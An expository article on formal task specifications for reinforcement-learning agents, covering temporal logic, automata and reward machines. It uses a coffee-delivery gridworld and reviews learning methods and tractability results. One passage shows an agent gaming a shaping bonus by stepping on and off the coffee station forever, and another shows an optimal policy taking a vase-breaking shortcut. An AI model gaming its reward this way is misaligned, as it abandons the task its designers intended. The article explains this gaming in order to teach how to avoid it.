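# Formal task specifications as a way for people to tell learning agents what to do: temporal logic, automata and reward machines

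## Tasks, rewards and formal specifications

A formal task specification is an explicit, symbolic statement of which behaviours count as doing a task. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error, and a formal specification is one way for people to tell it what to do. More often, people convey the task through numerical scores. Either a programmer writes a reward function that scores every step, or a neural network called a reward model supplies the scores after learning to predict how people rate and compare samples of the agent's behaviour.

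A person who writes a formal specification tells the agent how the task is structured. The specification can be a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what is true at different times. It can also be a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a record of what happened and accepts or rejects it. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each transition.

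Interest in these languages comes largely from the difficulty of writing good rewards by hand, which Adalat and Belardinelli still call a "pivotal challenge" in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025). In *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan expect a logical specification to make an agent's behaviour easier to specify and explain, to guarantee that the behaviour conforms to it, and perhaps to speed up learning. The guarantee holds only if the specification can be satisfied and the agent has found an optimal policy. A theorem cannot show whether people find behaviour easier to specify this way.

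### The agent and its reward

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) takes its examples from a small office divided into squares. The agent moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by stepping onto a coffee station, delivers it by stepping onto the office square, and breaks a decoration by stepping onto its square. The running example from here on is slightly adapted from one of the paper's tasks. The agent must fetch coffee, bring it to the office, and never step on a decoration.

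The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S (here, the squares on which the agent can stand);
- a set of actions A (the four moves);
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to every such step;
- a discount factor γ, usually somewhat below 1.

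"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t onwards is

rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, so the agent has a reason to take a shorter route to it. The agent doesn't know p or r at the start and learns about both by acting.

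A reward given as one number per step can express degree (a broken vase is worse than a late coffee), and every standard learning algorithm accepts it. But it doesn't include the reason for the reward. Suppose a programmer sets the reward to 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. In an early attempt, the agent receives 0 when it reaches the coffee station, 0 when it bumps into a wall, and 0 when it breaks a decoration, which ends the attempt. The agent can't use the reward to distinguish progress, irrelevance and failure until it completes the whole task by chance.

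If the programmer tries to fix this by adding a small reward, say 0.1, for arriving at the coffee station, the best policy may never deliver any coffee. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the office is ten steps away. An agent that has just reached the station can carry on to the office for a return of 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45. It can also step off the station and back on forever, collecting 0.1 every second step, for a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.53. The programmer knew that the 0.1 stood for "the first half is finished", but the agent receives only the number. Toro Icarte and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, yet the agent usually gets it as a black box. It can query the reward for a given step but cannot see the ideas from which the programmer built the function.

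### Why the coffee task needs memory

No choice of values for r(s, a, s′) can reward the coffee task correctly. When the agent steps from the corridor onto the office square, it should earn 1 for completing the task if it collected coffee earlier, and nothing otherwise. The square before, the move and the square after are identical in the two cases, so r(s, a, s′) must give both the same value. If that value is 1, the agent can earn it by walking straight to the office without coffee, and if it is 0, a proper delivery earns nothing either. A reward that depends on what happened earlier, and not only on the current state and action, is called non-Markovian. The rule about decorations also requires a non-Markovian reward, since a delivery should earn nothing if the agent broke a vase on the way.

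The policy also needs memory. In the corridor between the coffee station and the office, the agent should move towards the station before it picks up the coffee and towards the office afterwards. A policy that depends only on the current square must behave the same way both times.

A programmer can fix both problems by adding two yes-or-no variables to the state, "is carrying coffee" and "has broken a decoration". This is easy for such a small task, but Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that finding a good way to enlarge the state generally takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged space must stay small enough to compute with. With a formal specification, the person states which histories count as success, and a program works out what the agent has to remember.

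### Propositions, labels and traces

To state which histories count, the person first needs a vocabulary of propositions, which are named yes-or-no facts about the current situation. The coffee task needs three: *coffee* (the agent is on a coffee station), *office* (the agent is on the office square) and *decoration* (the agent is on a square with a decoration).

The labelling function L gives the propositions that are true at each step. Formally, L: S → 2^P, where S is the set of states, P is the set of propositions and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. With three propositions, L assigns each state one of eight subsets. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) lets L depend on the whole step (s, a, s′), so that a proposition can also stand for something the agent did.

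A trace is the sequence of sets that L produces during one run. A short successful run might give

{ }, {coffee}, { }, {office}

The agent starts on an empty square, reaches the coffee station, crosses another empty square and enters the office. This record omits squares, walls and directions, and a specification can refer only to what the record contains.

The choice of propositions affects how much the specification must express. Here *coffee* is true only when the agent visits the station. If the person had instead chosen "the agent is carrying coffee", which stays true after the pick-up, any single step with both "carrying coffee" and *office* true would count as a delivery. The detector would then keep track of the pick-up, so the specification would not need to.

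### Temporal logic over a trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) and adds operators about time. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, set out the meaning of four of them. Number the positions of a trace σ from 0, and write σ(j) for the part of the trace from position j onwards. A plain proposition is true of a trace if it belongs to the first set in it. Then

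- G x ("globally", or always) is true of σ if x is true of σ(j) for every j;
- F x ("finally", or eventually) is true of σ if x is true of σ(j) for at least one j;
- X x ("next") is true of σ if x is true of σ(1);
- x U y ("until") is true of σ if y is true of σ(j) for some j, and x is true of σ(i) for every i before j.

On the four-step trace above, these definitions give the following results.

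| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬decoration | true | no position contains *decoration* |
| F office | true | position 3 contains *office* |
| X coffee | true | position 1 contains *coffee* |
| X office | false | position 1 does not contain *office* |
| ¬office U coffee | true | *coffee* holds at position 1, and *office* is false at position 0 |
| coffee U office | false | *office* first holds at position 3, but *coffee* is false at position 0 |

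Operators nest, and nesting is how a formula fixes an order. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) is true if there is some position at which *coffee* holds and from which *office* holds now or later. Position 1 qualifies. Compare F coffee ∧ F office, which asks for both visits in any order. On the trace {office}, { }, {coffee}, { }, where the agent looks in at the office first and fetches coffee afterwards, F coffee ∧ F office is true and F(coffee ∧ F office) is false. The whole task is

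F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces. Many reinforcement-learning tasks end, and for these there is LTLf, which has nearly the same syntax but is defined over traces with a last position N. "Every j" and "some j" then cover only positions up to N, and X x requires that a next position exists. X x is therefore false at the last step for any x, including ¬decoration. LTLf also has a weak next operator, which is always true at the last step.

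Moving from infinite to finite traces changes what familiar formulas mean. In LTL, ¬X a ("it is not the case that a holds next") and X ¬a ("next, a does not hold") are equivalent. In LTLf they differ at the last step, where there is no next step, so ¬X a is true and X ¬a is false. In LTL, G F a means that a holds infinitely often, which is a natural way to ask a robot to keep returning to a place on its patrol. On a finite trace, the same formula requires only that a holds at the last position, because F a must be true at every position, including the last. If someone copies the patrol task from LTL to LTLf, the robot only has to be at that place when the trace ends.

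Finite traces can also shorten a specification. Greenman and colleagues imagine a philosopher who, if she wants ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. Expressing the same requirement in LTL takes an extra proposition, *melted*, and clauses requiring that the ice cream eventually melts, that it then stays melted, and that she eats it before it melts. The shorter formula works only if whoever defines the trace ends it at the right point. Similarly, in the coffee task, G ¬decoration protects the decorations only until the episode ends.

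Neither logic measures anything; signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical signals and time intervals, for requirements such as "reach the office within thirty seconds".

### The same task as a reward machine

A reward machine expresses the coffee task as a small diagram with four states: *no coffee*, *has coffee*, *done* and *failed*. The machine starts in *no coffee*. At every step it reads the set of true propositions, follows the matching arrow and outputs the reward written on it.

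| Current state | What is true at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | decoration | failed | 0 |
| no coffee | coffee and not decoration | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | neither coffee nor decoration | no coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | decoration | failed | 0 |
| has coffee | office and not decoration | done | 1 |
| has coffee | neither office nor decoration | has coffee | 0 |

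The machine stops when it reaches *done* or *failed*. On the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, {office} it passes through *no coffee*, *has coffee*, *has coffee* and *done*, and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. If the agent visits the office before getting coffee, the machine stays in *no coffee* and outputs 0.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, define a reward machine as a tuple with six parts. With T for the terminal states and P for the propositions, it reads

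⟨U, u₀, T, P, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and T is the subset of states in which the machine stops. The transition function δᵤ: U × 2^P → U gives the next machine state, and the reward function δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward. In the coffee task, U has four members, u₀ is *no coffee*, T contains *done* and *failed*, and δᵣ is zero everywhere except on the transition from *has coffee* to *done*.

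The machine state supplies the missing memory. A reward that is non-Markovian over squares becomes Markovian over pairs of a square and a machine state, because the state *has coffee* records everything about the past that still affects the reward. An agent whose policy uses both the square and the machine state can walk one way along the corridor before it picks up the coffee and the other way afterwards.

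Definitions of reward machines vary slightly. The 2018 version has no terminal states, so the diagram for the coffee task has two states that the machine never leaves and that yield no further reward. That version also lets each transition output an entire reward function over (s, a, s′), and calls a machine "simple" when all its outputs are constants, as in the table above. The general form is useful when part of the reward does not depend on the propositions. In 2020 Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with a reward machine that gave a reward for completed laps and subtracted a penalty on every step for the force that the robot applied to its joints.

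The formula and the machine for the coffee task disagree if the episode continues after the delivery and the agent then steps on a decoration. The formula is false of that trace, because G ¬decoration applies to all of it, but the machine has already given the reward and stopped in *done*. They agree if the episode ends with the delivery. Alechina and Logan handle this in the formula itself. In their version, where the agent has to bring both coffee and mail, the formula also requires the agent to stop once it is back at the office and stay stopped.

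A reward machine needs only one state to express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can distinguish histories by any property that a regular expression can describe, including sequences, loops and conditions. The 2018 examples include a patrol of four locations, in which the machine gives a reward of 1 at the last location and returns to its initial state, and a delivery of coffee and mail in either order, in which the diagram branches and joins again. Li and colleagues note that reward machines can express everything that LTLf can. Reward machines can also give different rewards for different degrees of success, whereas a formula is only true or false. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can count only up to a fixed number. It can check for three deliveries, but not whether there were as many deliveries as requests when the number of requests has no upper bound.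 Alechina and Logan list extensions that add a stack or counters for such tasks, and with two counters the machine can represent anything that a Turing machine can.

### From the advice taker to reward machines

The idea of instructing a program by stating what one wants goes back to the advice taker, which McCarthy (1959) proposed in *Programs with Common Sense*. He presented the paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. People were to improve the advice taker's behaviour by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted from it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy compared instructing a machine through commands with doing so through declarative sentences. A list of commands runs faster and doesn't rely on knowledge already in the machine. Declarative sentences have logical consequences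 that the machine can draw, depend less on their order, and require the instructor to know less about the machine's current state. The formula for the coffee task is declarative in this sense because it contains no moves.

McCarthy held that to learn something, a program "must first be capable of being told it". His advice taker was to find its actions by deduction, without rewards or trial and error. Yet his requirements for an intelligent system included concepts of partial success because, he argued, decisive successes and failures are too rare on difficult problems. In 2025, Adalat and Belardinelli addressed nearly the same problem. They argued that specifications that are only true or false give the agent sparse rewards, and they replaced the two truth values with a graded scale.

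Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove combined temporal logic with rewards in 1996, in work on planning. In one of their examples, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier, perhaps within the last k steps. They assign a number to each of several temporal formulas, and the agent's reward at each step is the sum of the numbers for the formulas true at that step. The formulas describe the past, using operators such as "once" (at some time in the past) and "since", because a reward should depend on what has already happened. The researchers' algorithm labels each state with a formula that summarises the relevant history, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve.

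Bacchus and colleagues also show that a phrase like "achieve the goal" can have several meanings. It could mean rewarding every step at which the goal holds, which encourages the agent to linger there. It could also mean rewarding only the first such step, every step from then on, or the goal at most once in every k steps. Each reading has its own short formula, so the person has to choose one. The 0.1 for reaching the coffee station rewarded every step at which the goal held, but the programmer had meant to reward only the first.

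Over the next two decades, other researchers applied LTL to Markov decision processes and then to reinforcement learning. They often translated the formula into an automaton and rewarded the agent when the automaton accepted. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues started from the reward function instead and gave it a form the agent can inspect, so the two stages of coffee delivery are available to the agent from the start. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed that people write in whichever formal language suits them and that software translate the result into a reward machine, which learning algorithms can use as a common format.

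### What the person has to supply

In this approach, the person supplies a set of propositions, a detector for each, and a formula or diagram that relates the propositions in time. Some reward values usually still have to be chosen. In the table above, a broken decoration yields 0, so the agent loses only the reward it might still have earned, whereas Alechina and Logan assign minus infinity to the same kind of transition. The word "never" in the task doesn't determine either value.

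The vocabulary is easy to overlook because researchers mostly work in simulators, where a detector for *office* needs only the agent's coordinates. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly all deep-learning methods in this field still depended on such hand-built labelling functions. They compare a specification without a detector to being told by one's boss to "get the *dax*" without knowing what a dax is. When the agent has a camera instead of coordinates, the detector is usually a trained classifier, which makes mistakes.

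Someone who gives scalar feedback supplies only a score for a step or a run, without any vocabulary or structure for describing the task. Comparative feedback, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to train reward models, requires even less, since the person only picks the better of two runs. If the agent fetches coffee and then enters the office in one run, and enters the office and then fetches coffee in the other, a person who prefers the first may be applying the rule about order, but may also prefer runs that end in the office, or the shorter path if the lengths differ. Further comparisons can rule out the alternatives one by one, whereas the formula F(coffee ∧ F office) excludes them at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote in 2020 that demonstrations and feedback are useful stand-ins for a task specification but do not specify the task itself.

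Reward machines do not protect against a bad specification. A designer may forget to penalise some unwanted change to the surroundings, and the agent will then do what the machine rewards. If the designer of the coffee task had left out the proposition *decoration*, traces would not record a broken vase, and no formula over the remaining propositions could forbid breaking one. A person comparing two recordings of the agent side by side might well have noticed the broken vase.

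## How a written task becomes a training signal

A learning algorithm needs a number after every step, but a formula gives only one truth value for a whole trace. To produce these numbers, software translates the formula into a finite automaton and runs it alongside the environment. The agent observes the automaton's current state along with its surroundings, and receives a reward when the automaton makes certain transitions.

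### From formula to automaton

The automaton is deterministic, meaning its current state and the set of true propositions determine its next state. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole trace.

One way to build the automaton from an LTLf formula is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the coffee task, F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration, only four such requirements are possible.

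| What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Automaton state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | no coffee | no |
| F office ∧ G ¬decoration | has coffee | no |
| G ¬decoration | done | yes |
| nothing can satisfy the formula any more | failed | no |

Reading *coffee* in the first state leaves the second requirement, reading *office* in the second leaves the third, and reading *decoration* anywhere leads to the last. No square is both a coffee station and the office, so *coffee* and *office* are never true at the same time. These four requirements are the states of the reward machine for the same task.

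*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) turns such an automaton into a reward machine by keeping its states and transitions and adding a reward to each transition. Under Alechina and Logan's rule, a transition into an accepting terminal state yields a positive reward such as 1, a transition into any other terminal state yields minus infinity, and all remaining transitions yield 0. The same method works for regular expressions and several other temporal logics.

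The translation can produce a very large automaton. Software usually builds a nondeterministic automaton first, in which one input can lead to several next states, and then converts it into a deterministic one. Each stage can increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the number of states grows like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is about four billion for n = 5. Many useful formulas, including the one for the coffee task, need far fewer states, and Camacho and colleagues report that translation tools work well in practice.

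Infinite traces need more care because they have no last state. Camacho and colleagues identify two kinds of LTL formula that an ordinary finite automaton can still handle. A safe formula says that some bad beginning never occurs, and a co-safe formula says that some good beginning eventually does. The patrol formula G F a is neither. Its automaton accepts or rejects a run based on which states the run visits infinitely often, which no finite part of the run can determine. A programmer can reward the agent each time the automaton passes through a good state, but no single transition marks the task as complete.

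A reward machine can also come from a plan. Alechina and Logan describe methods that start from a model of high-level actions such as "get mail" and "get coffee", use a planner to find a sequence of actions that achieves the task, and convert the sequence into a machine. A version from 2024 uses all the partially ordered plans for the task, so the machine allows any order of actions that at least one of those plans allows. A method published in 2026 uses a model checker, a program that verifies properties of a system, to find a strategy for the task, then converts that strategy into a reward machine.

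### Running the machine alongside the environment

Suppose the agent stands on square s, the machine is in state u, and the agent takes action a. Then

1. the environment moves the agent to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a);
2. the labelling function reports the propositions true of this step, L(s, a, s′);
3. the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′));
4. the agent observes the pair ⟨s′, u′⟩ and chooses its next action.

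These pairs are the states of a new decision process, the product of the environment and the machine. Its transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The transition probabilities and the reward depend on nothing earlier than the current pair and action, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task with its reward machine. An algorithm that finds optimal policies for ordinary Markov decision processes will therefore find them here too, unchanged.

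This works only if the agent can evaluate the labelling function while it acts. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues explain, it cannot keep track of u, and its policy has to depend on the whole history again.

The memory adds states. On a floor of 100 squares, a machine with four states gives 400 pairs of square and machine state, and the agent still has decisions to make in 200 of them. A deadline makes the product much larger. If the agent must deliver within 200 steps, the machine has to count the steps, so each of its two active states becomes 200 states, giving up to 40,000 pairs on the same floor. In the worst case, the double-exponential growth of the automaton carries over to the product.

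### Learning the coffee task

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in the pair ⟨s, u⟩ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The fraction of the way is the learning rate.

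Suppose γ = 0.9 and the shortest safe route reaches the coffee station on the fourth step and the office on the ninth. The reward of 1 on the ninth step is then worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43, at the start. A run that breaks a decoration or never completes the task is worth 0.

If the learning rate is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0, the first delivery raises the estimate for the final move to 0.5 and changes nothing else. A second delivery by the same route raises the estimate for the second-to-last move to 0.225. The reward's effect reaches one step further back with each delivery, and no estimate changes until the agent delivers its first coffee by chance. The machine state gives the agent the memory it needs, but the reward is as sparse as before.

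### Rewards for partial progress

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make learning faster. The bonus of 0.1 for reaching the coffee station was an attempt at this, and it failed because the agent could collect the bonus again and again. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids the problem. It assigns each state a number Φ, the potential, and replaces the reward r for a step by

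r + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues computed the potentials from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small game in which the player chooses which propositions are true at each step. With γ = 0.9, the value of this game is 1 in *has coffee*, where the next move can deliver the coffee, 0.9 in *no coffee*, and 0 in the two terminal states. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of these values as the potentials, but a programmer could also use the values themselves. The table gives the total reward per step under both conventions.

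| Step | Without shaping | Potentials 0.9, 1, 0 | Potentials −0.9, −1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in *no coffee* | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| collect coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay in *has coffee* | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| deliver | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| break a decoration before collecting coffee | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| break a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Both columns have the same optimal policies as the original, although their numbers differ. In the discounted sum of the shaping terms over a run, every potential except the initial state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the initial state's potential remains. With positive potentials every run loses 0.9, so the nine-step delivery is worth 0.43 − 0.9 = −0.47 and every failure is worth −0.9. With negative potentials every run gains 0.9, so the delivery is worth 1.33 and every failure 0.9. For example, an agent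 that stands still forever collects 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9.

The two conventions can still affect learning, because an agent in training doesn't know these totals yet. Under the published convention, it gets 0.9 at once for stepping on a decoration and only 0.09 for walking past. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this oddity and explain why they can't remove it by giving *failed* a different potential from *done*. The method needs equal potentials in all terminal states, because otherwise the last term would not cancel and the total added to a run would depend on how it ended.

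Their experiments started every estimate at 2, the highest return that the shaped coffee task offers from any state. Untried moves therefore looked better than breaking a vase. With positive potentials, breaking a vase immediately loses the agent 0.9, but delivering the coffee brings no reward, and the agent has to learn that delivering is good because it ends the losses.

### Using one experience several times

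Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. An algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary decision process learns only that this move earned nothing in the state *no coffee*. But the reward machine is available to the algorithm, which can look up what the same move would have earned in *has coffee*. The machine would have gone to *done* and output 1. The algorithm can store both facts:

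- ⟨corridor, no coffee⟩, move, reward 0, ⟨office, no coffee⟩
- ⟨corridor, has coffee⟩, move, reward 1, ⟨office, done⟩

The second experience never happened, but it is accurate because the chance of getting from the corridor to the office does not depend on the machine state. By the time the agent finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real step, it generates one experience for each machine state. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning is off-policy, and with CRM it is still guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An earlier method from 2018, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate table or neural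 network for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. The two methods are equivalent when both use tables.

A third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), uses the machine's structure to divide the task. The agent learns one sub-policy for each arrow in the diagram, and a higher-level policy decides which arrow to pursue. For a task that requires both coffee and mail, one sub-policy fetches coffee first, another fetches mail first, and the higher-level policy can start with whichever item is closer.

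Each sub-policy is trained to complete its own arrow as fast as possible, which can make the overall route worse. Suppose one coffee station is three steps from the agent and nine from the office, while another is five steps from the agent and four from the office. The sub-policy for coffee goes to the first, so the delivery takes twelve steps instead of nine. HRM can therefore converge to a suboptimal policy even with unlimited experience.

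### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in 2018 in two gridworlds and one environment with a continuous state space, where it found better policies faster than hierarchical methods did. They had picked the sub-policies for the hierarchical methods by hand. Every experiment trained the agent on several tasks at once, so some readers concluded that QRM needed several tasks to work.

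The 2020 experiments included single tasks, and HRM derived its sub-policies from the machine automatically. The baseline was ordinary learning on the product of the environment and the machine. Since the baseline agent also observes the machine state, any advantage over it comes from using the machine's structure and not just from having memory.

In the office, the agent rotated through four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, always without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and did far better than the baseline. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. When the agent's only task was to deliver both items, CRM still led, but by a smaller margin. The gaps were much larger in a Minecraft-like gridworld, where Toro Icarte and colleagues called plain Q-learning "hopeless". The agent had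 ten crafting tasks there, each with two to five steps such as getting wood and using a workbench.

The simulated running robot, which moves by applying forces to six joints, had two tasks. One was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the robot averaged about nine laps with CRM and six with HRM. With CRM it learned to brake before the turning point, whereas under the HRM sub-policies it ran at full speed until it reached the point and overshot. The baseline was no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

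In the second task, the robot had to pass through five checkpoints once, with a reward only at the last one. CRM helps little here because imagining a different machine state rarely turns an ordinary step into a rewarded one. With HRM, which gives its sub-policies a bonus at every checkpoint, the robot reached the end in fewer than 90 steps. With CRM, it got there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable overall.

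CRM and HRM need less experience but usually more computation, because they perform many updates for each real step. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured these average running times.

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| moving coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
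| running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

The trade-off is worthwhile when steps are hard to collect, as they are on a physical robot. However, all of these experiments ran in simulators, where steps are easy to collect, and used perfect detectors.

The evidence for automatic shaping is weaker. It helped the baseline and CRM in both gridworlds, but it made HRM worse in the office and made every method worse on ten tasks with moving coloured balls. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe during learning, also reports problems with potentials based on distances between automaton states. With one algorithm, learning became slightly unstable and ended at a suboptimal policy. With another, the agent fell back on the safest behaviour available and earned no reward. A different form of potential-based shaping, based on cycles, improved both algorithms. These failures are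 consistent with the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policies, because the theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find one.

### Additions since 2024

If the potential depends only on the machine state, every square gives the same shaped reward until the agent finds coffee, so the reward doesn't indicate whether the agent is getting closer. Li and colleagues addressed this in 2025. Their agent learns a small set of value functions, which estimate how much return it can expect from a given situation, from a fixed set of recorded runs labelled with the true propositions. It then combines these functions to approximate the value function of any reward machine over the same propositions, and uses the result for shaping. In an image-based gridworld and a simulated robotics environment, the agent learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings, while methods that did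 not use the structure of the language failed.

Another problem was that each new reward machine required new training. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they didn't know how to train a policy that would generalize to unseen reward machines. For LTL, *DeepLTL* (2024) presented an agent that could satisfy many new formulas without further training, including formulas over infinite traces.

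*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for reward machines written by a language model. Each machine state comes with a short instruction such as "pick up a blue key", and the policy receives a numerical encoding of it. Similar instructions have similar encodings, so what the agent learns about blue keys can help it with red ones. After training on two tasks, the agent solved a third that recombined familiar subgoals. The researchers also trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once and removed parts of the system in turn. Performance stayed high only when the agent had both the machine's rewards and the encodings. Without the encodings, it struggled because it couldn't tell which subgoal was active, and without the machine's rewards, it had only a weak learning signal. These averages come from just three runs with different random seeds.

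### Why "eventually" and "forever" are hard to learn

None of these methods removes a more basic limit. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when an agent can learn to satisfy an LTL formula with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. This means that after N sampled steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

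They proved that this is possible only for finitary formulas. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace settle whether the formula is true. "*a* holds now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. F a and G a are not finitary, because a trace in which *a* has not yet happened may still satisfy F a, and a trace in which *a* has always held may still violate G a.

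In their central example, with doors in place of abstract states, an agent stands in front of two doors that look alike. One leads to the coffee room and the other to a stairwell with no way back. Each attempt to open a door succeeds with a small probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The task is F coffee. An agent that keeps trying the coffee-room door reaches the coffee with probability 1, however small p is, while one that keeps trying the stairwell door never does.

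If no door opens in N attempts, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, the agent has learned nothing and can only guess. Its guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements of the doors. To keep the risk of a wrong policy below δ it needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives 16 attempts if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. The task "never enter the stairwell" has the same problem, because a thousand harmless attempts at a door do not prove that it is the safe one.

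A deadline changes this. If the agent has to reach the coffee within 100 steps and p is 0.001, the right door has about a 0.095 probability of opening in time. Choosing the wrong door therefore lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.095, which is acceptable if ε is 0.1. The rarer an event is, the less it matters to a task with a deadline, whereas "eventually" and "forever", which set no deadline, give full weight to events so rare that the agent may never see them in training.

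The proof for other formulas builds on this example. Yang and colleagues show that for every non-finitary formula there is an endless, repeating trace whose outcome can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. For F office, this is the trace that stays in the corridor forever, which violates the formula even though a visit to the office at any point would satisfy it. With suitable labels on the states, satisfying the formula then amounts to finding the right door.

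They also ran existing algorithms on such environments and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed to reach a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply as p fell.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways around the theorem. A person can write finitary specifications, though in plain LTL "*a* holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. An algorithm can report whatever ε it achieved, though this may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Knowing the smallest transition probability in the environment makes a guarantee possible again. A person can also change the objective, for example by giving each temporal operator a random time limit.

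Discounting also changes the objective. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, choosing the right door is worth only about 0.01, so a wrong guess barely lowers the discounted return. Yang and colleagues left open whether reward machines are learnable, but they note that discounted Markov decision processes are learnable in this sense. The product of the environment and a reward machine is such a process if γ is below 1, the rewards are bounded and the labelling function is correct.

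The agent's guarantee then applies to a slightly different task. Suppose a safe route always delivers the coffee on step 20, for a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. A shortcut delivers it on step 9 half the time and breaks a vase on step 5 the other half. If a broken vase yields 0, as in the reward machine for the coffee task, the shortcut has an expected return of about 0.22, so the optimal policy takes it. The formula is then true in only half the runs, although the safe route would make it true in all of them.

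Alechina and Logan state that an optimal policy for a reward machine built from an LTLf formula is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if that is possible. The example shows how much this guarantee depends on their penalty of minus infinity. A penalty of 0.3 would also be enough on this floor, but another floor could need a larger one. Minus infinity works on every floor that has a safe route. If every route carries some risk, however small, every attempt has an expected return of minus infinity, and the best policy is to stand still.

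### What each formalism can express

Some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward even if the agent needs no memory to carry them out. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markovian reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and may keep to either side, as long as it is the same side in both. "Always left" and "always right" should both be optimal. But if a Markovian reward makes both optimal, then left and right are equally good in each corridor, so going left in the first and right in the second is optimal too.

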